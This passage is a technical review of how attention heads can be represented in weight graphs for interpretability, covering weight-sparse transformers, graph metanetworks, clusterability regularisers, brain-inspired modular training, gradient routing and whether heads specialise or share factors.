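Rotating channels usually makes zero weights non-zero. In the two-channel case, the identity matrices have two non-zero weights each, and the rotated ones have four each. A model limited to four non-zero weights for this head can't use the rotated version, but it can still reorder the channels and rescale each one. Reordering doesn't change the graph, and balancing the query and key weights fixes the scale.

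OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each nonzero query, key or value weight connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one channel, so channels can be nodes in a circuit, as neurons can. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit in a sparse model and in a dense model with a similar loss on training text. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Deleting a circuit's nodes while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so the model needed them.

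Part of this gap may come from the choice of units, because a circuit's size depends on what counts as a node. A dense model's channels may be a bad choice, in which case another basis would give it smaller circuits. The sparse models also have an advantage in the residual stream, where activations became sparser as the researchers removed more weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as a dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. The paper suggests that the same methods could work on dense models once researchers find an interpretable basis for those models' parameters.

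Sparsity doesn't always single out one set of channels, though. If a QK product has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the query matrix can be the identity while the key matrix holds all four entries, or the other way round. Both versions have six non-zero weights, but their channels read different combinations of coordinates.

The constraint also applies only to models trained under it. OpenAI's researchers connect a sparse model to an existing dense one through *bridges*, linear maps between the two models' internal representations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. The bridges can relate a circuit in the sparse model to activity in the dense one, but they translate activations rather than weights, so the dense model's own query and key channels remain arbitrary.

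### Graphs for networks that read weights

Researchers who build metanetworks, networks that take another network's weights as input, face the same problem. A metanetwork might predict how accurate a model is or which data it was trained on, and it should give the same answer for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Graph metanetworks turn the model into a graph and process it with a graph neural network, whose predictions don't depend on the order of the nodes. The graph's design determines which changes to the weights the metanetwork ignores.

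Lim and colleagues give an attention layer one node for each input coordinate, each channel and each output coordinate. The query, key and value weights for the same channel number all lead to the same node, and the output weights leave from it. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024) uses the same nodes. It leaves out the dot product and the softmax, which have no parameters, and relies on the graph neural network to approximate them. For one attention layer of the original transformer, this graph has 1,536 nodes and about a million edges, one for each weight.

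Wolanowsky and colleagues criticise the shared nodes for tying query channel 1 to value channel 1, although nothing in the head connects the two. This tie affects clusterability. For example, a head might have two channels of each kind, with all the weight of its first query, key, value and output channels in cluster A and all the weight of its second channels in cluster B. With shared nodes, C is 1. Swapping the two value channels, along with their output weights, doesn't change the function, but it leaves each node with half its squared weight in each cluster and reduces C to 0.5.

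The shared nodes also don't show which head a channel belongs to, so two models that behave differently can have the same graph. Suppose that, for one pair of tokens, the products of query and key in head 1's two channels are 2 and −2, while those in head 2 are both 0. Both heads have a score of 0. Exchanging the first channels of the two heads changes the scores to −2 and 2, but the graph is the same apart from the order of its nodes. Lim and colleagues suggest labelling each node with the number of its head, but didn't do this in their experiments, which used layers with two heads. The labels would distinguish the two models, but they would also make the graph depend on the order of the heads, which doesn't affect the function.

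Knyazev and colleagues refined the design in 2025 for a metanetwork that speeds up training by predicting a model's future weights. Wolanowsky and colleagues describe the graph as having separate nodes for query-key channels and value-output channels, plus one node per head that connects to all of that head's channels. It resembles a split graph with a node for every channel. Reordering the heads, or the channels within either of a head's circuits, leaves the graph the same, but moving a channel to another head changes it.

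### Two graphs for the same transformer

Wolanowsky and colleagues built two graphs of their own, GMT-P and GMT-GL. In GMT-P, each weight has its own edge, and a head is a chain of node layers:

residual stream → query-key channels → copy of the residual stream → value-output channels → residual stream

The four arrows carry the query, key, value and output weights in that order. The copy in the middle represents the source token, whose coordinates both the key and the value read. Edges without parameters join each coordinate of the residual stream to its copy. (Wolanowsky and colleagues call these coupling edges, but they mark two nodes as the same coordinate and do not join a QK node to an OV node.)

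GMT-GL uses the entries of the QK product to connect the residual stream directly to the copy, and the entries of the OV product to connect the copy directly to the next residual stream, without channel nodes. A head node connects to every coordinate in the copy to keep the head's coordinates together.

| Graph | Nodes inside a head | Edge weights | Changes to a head that leave the graph the same |
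|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues; Kofinas and colleagues | One set of channels for query, key and value | Single weights | Reordering all its channels together |
| Knyazev and colleagues | Separate query-key and value-output channels, and a head node | Single weights | Reordering either set of channels |
| GMT-P | Separate query-key and value-output channels, and a copy of the residual stream | Single weights | Reordering either set of channels |
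| GMT-GL | A copy of the residual stream and a head node | Entries of the two products | Any invertible M and N |

The original and rotated versions of the two-channel head have the same GMT-GL graph, because both have the identity as their QK product. Their GMT-P graphs differ because a 45-degree rotation isn't a reordering.

GMT-GL is larger because a product has more entries than the matrices multiplied to get it. With a residual stream of width D and d channels, the number of edges grows by a factor of D/(2d), which is 4 for the original transformer and 6 for GPT-2 small.

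Two graphs are isomorphic if we can match their nodes one to one so that all node labels, edges and edge weights agree. In their main theorem, Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two sets of weights for the same architecture have isomorphic GMT-GL graphs if and only if one of the listed symmetries turns the first set into the second. These symmetries include M and N for every head, as well as reorderings of heads, neurons, residual coordinates and vocabulary entries. The theorem for GMT-P is the same except that M and N may only reorder channels.

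The harder direction for GMT-GL is to show that if W_Q and W_K have the same product as W_Q′ and W_K′, and all four matrices have full rank, then an invertible M relates the two pairs.

1. Start from W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ W_K and multiply both sides on the right by W_K′ᵀ (W_K′ W_K′ᵀ)⁻¹. The inverse exists because W_K′ has full rank.
2. The left side becomes W_Q′ᵀ and the right side becomes W_Qᵀ G, where G = W_K W_K′ᵀ (W_K′ W_K′ᵀ)⁻¹.
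3. G must be invertible, because otherwise W_Q′ would have a lower rank than it does.
4. Substituting W_Q′ᵀ = W_Qᵀ G into the original equation gives W_K′ = G⁻¹ W_K. This is the change from the start of this section, with M = Gᵀ.

So M accounts for all of the freedom between query and key if the ranks are full. Otherwise the result fails. For example, if a one-channel head's query matrix is all zeros, its QK product is zero whether its key weight is 1 or 0, but multiplying 1 by an invertible number never gives 0.

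Even when the theorem's condition holds, two models with different graphs may still compute the same function, because the list of symmetries is incomplete. A graph neural network may also fail to distinguish two different graphs.

### How the graphs performed

Wolanowsky and colleagues tested the graphs on small language models. In one task, the metanetwork had to predict how much of the training text came from Shakespeare, simple children's stories and Wikipedia for each of 3,000 models with about 90,000 to 150,000 parameters. In another, it had to detect which of 4,000 models with roughly 4 million parameters had been trained further on Wikipedia. All the graph methods used the same kind of graph neural network.

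| Graph | Error in predicting the text mixture (KL divergence, lower is better) | Accuracy in detecting further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes (Lim; Kofinas) | 0.170 ± 0.012 | 83.7% |
| GMT-P | 0.124 ± 0.006 | 84.8% |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 ± 0.014 | 86.1% |

A plain network that took the weights as one long list scored 0.264 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. Training it on randomly transformed versions of the same models, including versions with random M and N, didn't help.

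On the text mixture, GMT-P brought most of the improvement, and allowing any invertible M and N added nothing measurable. GMT-P and GMT-GL still did better than the shared-node graph when the researchers removed the embedding and output vocabulary matrices from every graph, so the shared-node graph's lack of token embeddings doesn't fully explain its larger error. This suggests that the way the graphs represent the transformer's internal layers matters, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the shared channel nodes from that of other differences.

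GMT-GL led by 1.4 percentage points in detecting further training, even though its own training was limited to 130 passes through the data instead of 400 because the graphs were so large. But the table of results gives no margin of error for this task, so the lead could be noise.

In a third task, the metanetwork had to identify which individual weights the further training had changed. GMT-P was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the shared nodes. GMT-GL couldn't be used for this task, because its edges are entries of products rather than single weights. The same trade-off applies to a weight graph, because edges that don't depend on the arbitrary choice of channels no longer correspond to weights that a researcher could delete.

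Either graph can support good predictions and still be unsuitable for measuring modularity. A graph neural network can learn what each type of edge means, but a clustering algorithm uses edge strengths as given. In GMT-GL, the example head has one weighted edge inside cluster A and another inside cluster B, and only the head node links the two. If we ignore edges without parameters, C is 1. If we give each of the head node's four edges a weight of 1 and place the node in A, C falls to 0.67. Choosing these weights poses the same difficulty as choosing the weight of the coupling edge in the split graph.

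Such detailed graphs are also hard to use on large models because of the computation they require. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, note that Knyazev and colleagues evaluated their metanetwork on models with at most about 111 million parameters. On the largest model, the metanetwork could process only 5% of the edges and took over 10 seconds per prediction.

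Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' own metanetwork starts with a detailed graph and then merges each component, such as a layer or an attention head, into a single node, so the merged graph grows with the number of components rather than the number of weights. On image models with up to 86 million parameters, they report that it matches or outperforms metanetworks that keep the full graph throughout, while using less computation. A whole-head graph can therefore be a learned summary of a finer one. The merging step ignores the order of a head's channels, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the summary stays the same when the channels are rotated.

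## How have methods that train for modularity treated attention?

Most researchers who train networks to be modular have concentrated on layers other than attention. Filan and colleagues worked with multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. They rewarded clusterability during training and, separately, initialised networks with weights that were already clustered. Both methods made the networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Researchers who train transformers to be modular have to decide which attention weights to penalise and which to group together.

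### A clusterability loss for feed-forward layers

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, add the clusterability score C to the training loss:

L = L_CE − λ Σᵤ Cᵤ

L_CE is the ordinary prediction loss, and the sum runs over the weight matrices that the researchers want to make modular. λ sets how much weight modularity gets relative to prediction quality during training. The main text gives λ = 40 and the list of settings gives 20, but Golechha and colleagues say the results are stable across values of λ.

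The researchers choose the clusters arbitrarily, dividing the inputs and outputs of each matrix into contiguous blocks of equal size. With 64 neurons and four clusters, for example, the first 16 neurons form the first cluster. The researchers also tried spectral clustering. Grouping weights with similar gradients gave slightly better clusters at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

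Arbitrary clusters make sense for a network trained from scratch, because the neurons in a hidden layer start out interchangeable. They are a stronger constraint on a pretrained language model, whose neurons already have roles.

The language models in the study were pretrained. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text and applied the loss only to the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers. In Pythia-70m, two passes through the data were enough to remove most of the weight between clusters:

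| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In GPT-2 small, they also raised the clusterability of each matrix separately until performance began to drop. They could raise it further in the input matrices than in the output matrices in every layer except the first.

These scores cover only the feed-forward matrices. In GPT-2 small, those two matrices contain about 4.7 million weights per layer and the four attention matrices about 2.4 million, so the loss leaves out a third of each layer's weights. A head can still copy information from a coordinate in one cluster to a coordinate in another. Training could have encouraged this, since the loss does not penalize moving information between clusters through attention. A score of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that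 the feed-forward layers keep the clusters separate, but weak evidence that the model as a whole does.

### The one transformer with clustered attention

Golechha and colleagues applied the loss to attention in a much smaller model, with one layer, four heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream, trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They removed layer normalisation. The model solved the task completely, and they report that "every model component" became completely clusterable. Its embeddings had nearly the same Fourier structure as those of ordinary models trained on the task, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm.

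The paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the attention matrices or whether they kept the heads intact. The 2024 version has no transformer, so it doesn't answer this either. The general rule of equal contiguous blocks can be read in at least two ways. This section assumes four clusters, as in the image models, and 32 channels per head, the usual division of 128 channels among four heads.

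In the first reading, the query matrices of all the heads form one 128 × 128 matrix, and rows 1 to 32 belong to both the first head and the first cluster. When C reaches 1, the first head reads only coordinates 1 to 32, the second reads only coordinates 33 to 64, and so on. If the key, value and output matrices have the same layout, each head lies entirely inside one cluster, as a whole-head graph would require. This would happen only because the heads and clusters are the same size. With eight clusters, the same rule would split every head between two clusters.

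In the second reading, each head has its own 32 × 128 query matrix. The four clusters then get eight of its channels each. C can still reach 1, but the head's score becomes a sum over clusters:

score = (q₁ · k₁ + q₂ · k₂ + q₃ · k₃ + q₄ · k₄) / √d

where q₁ and k₁ contain the query and key channels in the first cluster. The softmax turns this sum into a single attention pattern, which all four clusters use for their values. If the first cluster alone determines the scores, deleting its contribution changes what the second cluster receives, just as in the example head. The clusters affect each other even though every matrix is perfectly clusterable.

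Golechha and colleagues argue that modular attention matrices make the search for circuits n times simpler when there are n non-intersecting clusters. This is plausible under the first reading, but under the second, a researcher studying one cluster would still need the other three to know where the head attends.

The readings also differ in how easily training could reduce the loss without making the head more modular. A head's channels can be rotated without changing what the head computes. Under the first reading, this has no effect on C, because all of the head's channels are in the same cluster. Under the second, rotation can change C, so some of the improvement could come from rotation alone.

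### Smaller circuits without specialised clusters

A modular network is useful for interpretability if its clusters are easier to study than the whole. Golechha and colleagues tested this partly by measuring circuit size. For each of the ten labels in CIFAR-10, they removed edges that didn't contribute to the model's answer and counted the parameters that remained. The circuits in ordinary models had 61% more parameters on average than those in clustered models.

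*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reports the same average, 61.25%. It used a different loss, based on plain weights instead of squared ones, and chose its clusters by spectral clustering after one pass through the data. An exact match between two separate experiments would be surprising, so the two papers probably report the same experiment. The difference ranged from 33% to 90% across the labels. On MNIST, it ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%.

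Sparsity might explain much of this. With four equal clusters, a perfectly clusterable matrix keeps at most a quarter of its weights, so a circuit search has fewer edges to keep. Comparing the clustered network with an equally sparse one without clusters would show how much the clusters contribute.

The evidence that clusters specialise is less convincing. In the image models, the researchers switched clusters on and off one at a time. One cluster, for example, was enough on its own to recognise deer, and the model failed to recognise them without it. In GPT-2 small, they took predictions that the full model got right and ran the model with only one of its four clusters switched on. About 30% of these predictions needed more than one cluster in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model.

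An appendix to Golechha and colleagues' paper gives a reason to doubt their claim that the clusters specialise. For many of the modular model's predictions, three of the four clusters each got the answer right when run alone and only one failed, so the three were interchangeable for that prediction. If the clusters were specialised, one would succeed and three would fail. Attention may also explain part of the result, because the clusters were in the feed-forward layers and the heads presumably kept working throughout the test.

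The 2024 paper and the first 2025 version both report that clusters specialise in particular labels. The final version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes instead that clustered models have smaller circuits but don't show more task specialisation, and it suggests that the researchers may have been working at the wrong level of granularity. If so, attention heads are one alternative to blocks of neurons. Both earlier versions list clustering attention heads as future work.

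### Placing attention weights in space

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) doesn't need cluster labels. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every neuron a position and penalise long connections, because connections in a brain cost more when they are longer. The training loss becomes

L = L_pred + λ Σ |w| · (horizontal distance + y)

where the sum runs over all the weights w, and y is the fixed vertical distance between two layers. (Biases have a similar penalty.) If the horizontal scale is zero, this is the ordinary L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights. Otherwise neurons with strong connections tend to end up near each other, and a researcher can see the modules in a drawing of the network.

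Gradient descent can get stuck with a useful long connection that it can't shorten gradually. So every 200 steps or so, the method picks the neurons with the largest total weight and tries swapping each one with others in its layer. It keeps a swap if the connections get shorter. A swap moves a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, so the network still computes the same function.

Liu and colleagues extend this to transformers with a simple rule: any parameter matrix that multiplies a vector counts as a linear layer. The query, key, value and output matrices all qualify. The softmax and the product of queries and keys have no parameters, so the penalty ignores them. Swaps need more care:

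- Two channels can swap places only if they belong to the same head, because heads work independently.
- Two whole heads in the same layer can also swap places.
- The residual stream must have the same order in every layer, because all the layers read from it and write to it.

They also removed layer normalisation, which works against sparsity.

The units in this scheme are channels, so it is closer to a very fine split graph than to a whole-head graph. We can see the difference by giving the example head positions. Put coordinates 1 to 4 of the residual stream at horizontal positions 0 to 3, let y be 0.5, and keep all four weights at 1. The lowest possible cost depends on which parts of the head have to share a position:

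| Parts that share a position | Horizontal distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the query, key and value channels are free | 1 | 3 |
| Query with key | 2 | 4 |
| The whole head | 4 | 6 |

BIMT uses the first row. Its penalty doesn't include the distance between the query and key channels that a head multiplies together, so the query channel can sit above coordinate 1 and the key channel above coordinate 2. The penalty also doesn't include the distance between the attention pattern and the values it selects. In the split graph, the coupling edge has a weight of zero.

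The penalty improves on the clusterability score by discouraging arbitrary rotations. In the earlier two-channel head, the query and key matrices were both the identity, so the absolute weights in each added up to 2. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees raises each sum to 2.83 without changing what the head computes. The sparse part of the penalty is therefore lower for the unrotated version, which is easier to read. It also discourages enlarging the query weights while shrinking the key weights to match, because the sum of two positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal.

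Liu and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. The input contained x₁, y₁ and x, where y₁ = w x₁ for an unknown number w, and the model had to predict wx. BIMT made the network extremely sparse, while the test loss rose from 0.00007 to 0.00018, which is still small. Several coordinates of the residual stream were related to w, but only in nonlinear combinations, and no single coordinate determined it.

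Each layer had only one head, so the experiment couldn't show whether heads would divide among modules. Liu and colleagues class multi-head attention as a design with modules built in explicitly, whereas BIMT lets modules emerge during training. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) reports that BIMT helps automated searches find better circuits faster, but the study used a perceptron trained on handwritten digits, so it adds no evidence about attention.

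### Setting the graph aside

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It decided against using a graph, arguing that there is no good way to choose the size of a graph for an attention layer because the layer's width depends on how many tokens it processes.

With only one token, the softmax has a single score and always returns 1, so the queries and keys have no effect. The post calls the attention block an identity transform in this case, though the value and output matrices still act. Using more tokens captures more of the attention but makes the graph larger. OPT-125M has 768 coordinates per token, so ten tokens need 7,680 nodes for every layer of the residual stream. It isn't clear how many tokens would be enough.

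This objection applies to a graph with separate nodes for each token. A weight graph avoids it only by leaving out the attention pattern.

The post instead compared the models' activations on news articles, machine learning papers and computer code. Activations were often more similar within a category than between categories, but the post found no strong evidence for or against modularity. It also looked for bottlenecks, where a layer passes on less information than its width allows, and found clear ones in the feed-forward layers but not in the attention layers.

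### Gradient routing and removable parts

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls where a network learns something instead of penalising its connections. During training, the method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the data, but leaves the forward pass unchanged. For some examples the mask is 0 in part of the network, so those examples can't change the weights there. As a result, one region learns mostly from the chosen data, and a researcher can delete that region later.

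In one experiment, a 303-million-parameter transformer was trained with the gradient masked wherever the next word was "California", so that only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 received a gradient at those positions. That coordinate became associated with California and with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", for which the gradient was not masked. Adding a number to the coordinate steered the model towards writing about California.

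This experiment assigns a residual coordinate to a topic but doesn't assign any heads. Every head in those layers can write to the coordinate, and the gradient can pass from there into every head's query, key and value weights. The gradient can also bypass the mask through attention. If a head copied information from an earlier word, the gradient continues to that word's position, where no mask applies, and can change earlier layers in any coordinate.

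A second method, Expand-Route-Ablate, makes part of the model removable:

1. Add extra dimensions to some layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the texts it should forget, lower the learning rate for the original dimensions, sometimes below zero, so that the extra ones do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra dimensions, then briefly fine-tune on the remaining texts to repair the damage.

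Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, which they wanted to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They describe the method as sending these tokens to designated feed-forward neurons, but their diagram also shows extra dimensions in the attention blocks.

Whether a head's four matrices learn together depends on where the gradient mask goes. Let r be the head's result before the output weights W_O are applied, and let δ be the gradient at the point where the head adds W_O r to the residual stream. The gradient for the output weights is δrᵀ. The query, key and value weights receive gradient only through r, where it equals W_Oᵀδ. A mask on the head's final contribution sets δ to zero, so none of the four matrices learn. A mask on r stops the query, key and value weights from learning but not the output weights.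 To treat the head as one unit, a researcher would need to mask the final contribution.

The effect of removal also depends on whether the removable part is a whole head or some channels inside one. Deleting a whole head only subtracts its output, and deleting a value channel with its output weights subtracts one term from that output. But deleting a query-key channel changes the attention pattern for every remaining value. If an extra channel supplies all of the example head's attention scores, deleting it changes the head's output, even though the head's value and output weights belong to the part that was supposed to stay. Whole heads are therefore safer to remove, at least when they don't share keys and values.

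### A regulariser for each graph

None of these methods directly rewards clustering in a whole-head graph or a split graph, but a reward for each can be derived from that graph's edge rules. The formulas and predictions below are derived here rather than taken from reported results.

Give each residual coordinate a fixed cluster. For one head and each cluster m, let

- Q_m be the sum of the squared query and key weights that read from cluster m
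- V_m be the sum of the squared value weights that read from cluster m and the squared output weights that write to it
- T be the sum of Q_m and V_m over all clusters, which is the head's total squared weight

In a whole-head graph, the head must choose one cluster for everything. In a split graph without a coupling edge, its two nodes can choose separately:

C_whole = max_m (Q_m + V_m) / T

C_split = (max_m Q_m + max_m V_m) / T

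The training loss is then L_CE − λ Σ C, where the sum runs over heads and C is one of these two scores. Terms for the feed-forward matrices can be added in the usual way.

Both regularisers add little computation. Each squares every weight once, which means 131,072 squares for a head in the original transformer. A training step already multiplies each weight by a number from every token in the batch, often many thousands of times. Choosing the best cluster is also easy, because heads in the same weight graph connect only through the residual coordinates, whose clusters are fixed. With four clusters, a head kept as one node has four options, and a split head has four for each node.

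However, choosing the best cluster for a head at every step could make an early chance assignment permanent. A head with random starting weights has nearly equal weight in every cluster. It is assigned to whichever cluster has slightly more, and the regulariser then enlarges the weights there and shrinks the others. Fixed labels, like those of Golechha and colleagues, avoid this feedback but assign heads to clusters arbitrarily from the start.

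The two regularisers treat some heads very differently. Each head in the table has four weights (query, key, value and output), all equal to 1. The letters give the cluster of the coordinate that each weight connects to.

| Query, key, value, output | C_whole | C_split | How cluster A can affect cluster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1.00 | 1.00 | It can't |
| A, A, A, B | 0.75 | 0.75 | Through the attention pattern and the copied value |
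| A, B, B, B | 0.75 | 0.75 | Through the query |
| A, A, B, B (the example head) | 0.50 | 1.00 | Through the query and the key |

### What the whole-head regulariser would do

A perfect score with the whole-head regulariser means that every head reads and writes in a single cluster. If the feed-forward layers keep to the same clusters, no information passes between clusters inside the network except through layer normalisation, which divides every coordinate by a length that depends on all of them. Each cluster could then be studied alone.

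Reaching that score may considerably reduce what the model can compute. If the example head's label is A, for instance, halving its value and output weights raises C_whole from 0.5 to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, but what the head writes falls from 4.52 to 1.13. The regulariser suppresses heads that let one cluster control when another copies something. With a large λ, the model might lose such heads altogether and become several narrow networks side by side, which could combine their answers only at the output.

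The model could also raise the score without changing what the example head computes, by enlarging its query weight and shrinking its key weight to match. When the two weights are equal, the gradient doesn't favour either one, but once they differ slightly, the regulariser makes the larger one grow faster. Training could therefore drift towards very uneven weights. Calculating the edges from the balanced form of each head would prevent this, but would require two singular value decompositions per head at every update of the score.

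### What the split regulariser would do

The split regulariser has no effect on the example head, because the head's score is already 1 and all the derivatives are zero. This protects useful heads whose two circuits work in different clusters, such as an induction head that matches on one kind of information and copies another.

The same tolerance creates a loophole when the task requires cluster A to influence cluster B. A head that copies a value from A to B loses a quarter of its score, while a head that does its matching in A and its copying in B loses nothing. Training would therefore favour sending the information through the attention pattern, which can carry a lot of influence, as in the earlier three-query example. The model could get a perfect score while its clusters still depend heavily on each other.

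A coupling edge of weight c would charge for this route. If the QK node is in cluster m and the OV node is in cluster n, the score becomes

C = (Q_m + V_n + c² · [m = n]) / (T + c²)

where the bracket is 1 if the two clusters are the same and 0 if they are not. With four clusters, there are now 16 pairs to compare for each head, which is still cheap. The harder problem is still choosing c.

Setting c to the fourth root of the product of the two circuits' norms stops the model from raising C by enlarging all its weights together, but the model can still raise C by enlarging only the query and key weights. If the example head's QK node is in A and its OV node is in B, tripling those weights raises the squared weights inside clusters from 4 to 20 but c² only from 1 to 3, so C rises from 0.80 to 20/23, or 0.87. The attention scores on the two-token text go from 2 and 0 to 18 and 0, and almost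 all the attention moves to one token. Small changes to the query then have hardly any effect, but a large enough change can still switch the head to a different token. The regulariser would therefore favour a change that makes cluster A's control of B more abrupt.

No published experiment appears to have compared the two regularisers. A fair comparison would train the same transformer with each regulariser to the same prediction loss, then change the activity in one cluster and measure the effect on the others. Repeating the measurement with the attention patterns frozen would test whether the split regulariser had pushed communication into those patterns. If it had, freezing them should remove most of the remaining influence between clusters.

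## Does an attention head do one job or several?

Both regularisers in the previous section assume that a head, or at least each of its two circuits, has a single place in the network, which may not be true of trained heads. One head may do several jobs, one job may span several heads, or a head's two circuits may work in different clusters. These situations affect a weight graph differently. The table illustrates this with the clusterability of three small invented cases, in which every weight is 1 and there are no coupling edges.

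| Situation | Invented case | Whole-head graph | Split graph | One node per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, two jobs | A head with two channels of each kind, one set entirely in cluster A and the other entirely in B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One job, two heads | Two heads that each do half of a job, with all their weights in A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuits in different clusters | The example head | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

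Splitting QK from OV helps only when the two circuits are in different clusters. If one head does two jobs, each circuit contains a piece of both, so the split graph scores no better. A job that spans two heads causes trouble if those heads also have other jobs. Otherwise, both heads can join the same cluster. The seemingly ideal results in the last column depend on having the right channels, which a head's function doesn't determine.

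A head with two jobs still has only one attention pattern. Suppose one job gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, while the other gives them 0 and 2. Either job alone would put 0.88 of the attention on its preferred token. Together the scores are 2 and 2, so each token gets only half the attention. Two jobs can therefore share a QK circuit without interfering only if they are active at different times or attend to the same tokens. An OV circuit is less restricted because it can carry several kinds of information from one token at once.

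### Independent factors, shared heads

Nobody knows in advance which jobs a language model has learned, so it is hard to tell which situation holds. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which the right computation is known. Several hidden processes, called factors, generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a running estimate of each factor's state and update each estimate independently.

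The model represents the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, so they don't overlap. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that this separation develops during training, even for a chain of five processes in which each one depends on those above it. If we treat each factor's subspace as a cluster, the residual stream is already neatly divided. The ICML study asks whether the heads divide in the same way, and finds that they need not. It describes three regimes:

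- Specialised: a head serves one factor.
- Composed: several heads together serve one factor.
- Shared: a head contributes to several factors.

Which regime emerges depends on the number of heads available, the course of training and the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) of the process that generates the data. In a simple process with eigenvalue λ, the influence of a token t steps back is proportional to λᵗ, which suggests why the spectrum matters. If two factors both have λ = 0.5, the same attention pattern suits both, so one head could serve them. If their eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.3, they need different patterns. If λ = −0.5, the influence alternates in sign (−0.5, 0.25, −0.125, and so on). Attention weights are never negative, so a single head whose OV circuit treats every token alike can't produce this alternation, but two heads with outputs of opposite sign can.

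Heads don't all specialise at once during training. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) develop a simplified model of multi-head attention to explain why, in practice, heads specialise in stages and many remain redundant. Their mathematical analysis shows that the model's heads start unspecialised and then align, one after another, with different directions in the data.

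Sharing is possible because the task fixes only the total that the heads contribute to each factor. Consider two factors, X and Y, with one residual coordinate each, and two source tokens. Suppose the correct update takes X from the tokens in proportions 0.7 and 0.3, and Y in proportions 0.3 and 0.7. Two different pairs of heads can do this:

| Model | Head | Attention to the two tokens | OV weight for X | OV weight for Y |
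|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shared | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the shared model, X receives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 from the first token, the same as in the specialised model. The other three totals also match. A researcher who examined each shared head separately would not find either factor's proportions in any attention pattern.

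The study's measure, *effective subspace attention*, combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits carry, and so recovers the contribution to each factor when single patterns are unreadable. For one-coordinate factors like these, we can write a simple version of the idea as

effective attention for X = Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ · wʰ_X

where wʰ_X is head h's OV weight for X. This gives 0.7 and 0.3 for both models. It is a better description of the computation than any single head's pattern, but it needs text to supply the attention weights, so it can't serve as an edge in a weight graph.

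In a weight graph, if the value and output weights are equal in size, each OV node has a clusterability of 1 in the specialised model and 0.75 in the shared one. No information passes between X and Y in either model's OV circuits. The shared model scores lower because its graph draws two independent paths as one node.

Sharing heads creates a risk in the QK circuit. If something about factor X changed the first shared head's attention to 0.5 and 0.5, the proportions for Y would move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8. In the specialised model, the same change would not affect Y. Heads that serve two independent factors therefore have to attend to tokens based on something unrelated to either factor, such as position, unless other heads compensate.

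The study shows that clean representations don't guarantee clean heads. Because its data are artificial, it doesn't show how often language models share heads in this way. That evidence has to come from models trained on text.

### Units that can cross head boundaries

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for units in a language model without assuming that they follow the boundaries between heads. The model has 67 million parameters, in four layers of six heads each. The method approximates each weight matrix by a sum of subcomponents:

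W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has rank one, so it reads a single direction v from its input and writes in a single direction u. The method treats the query matrices of all six heads as one tall matrix. Each u then has a section for every head, so one subcomponent can act in all of them. The method treats the key, value and output matrices similarly.

Many sets of subcomponents would add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the method uses causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token:

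1. A small network predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token shouldn't affect the model's output, and 1 means that it has to stay.
2. The method scales each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. It picks some of these numbers at random and others to do as much damage as possible.
3. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and also penalises high importance, so that each token relies on as few subcomponents as possible.

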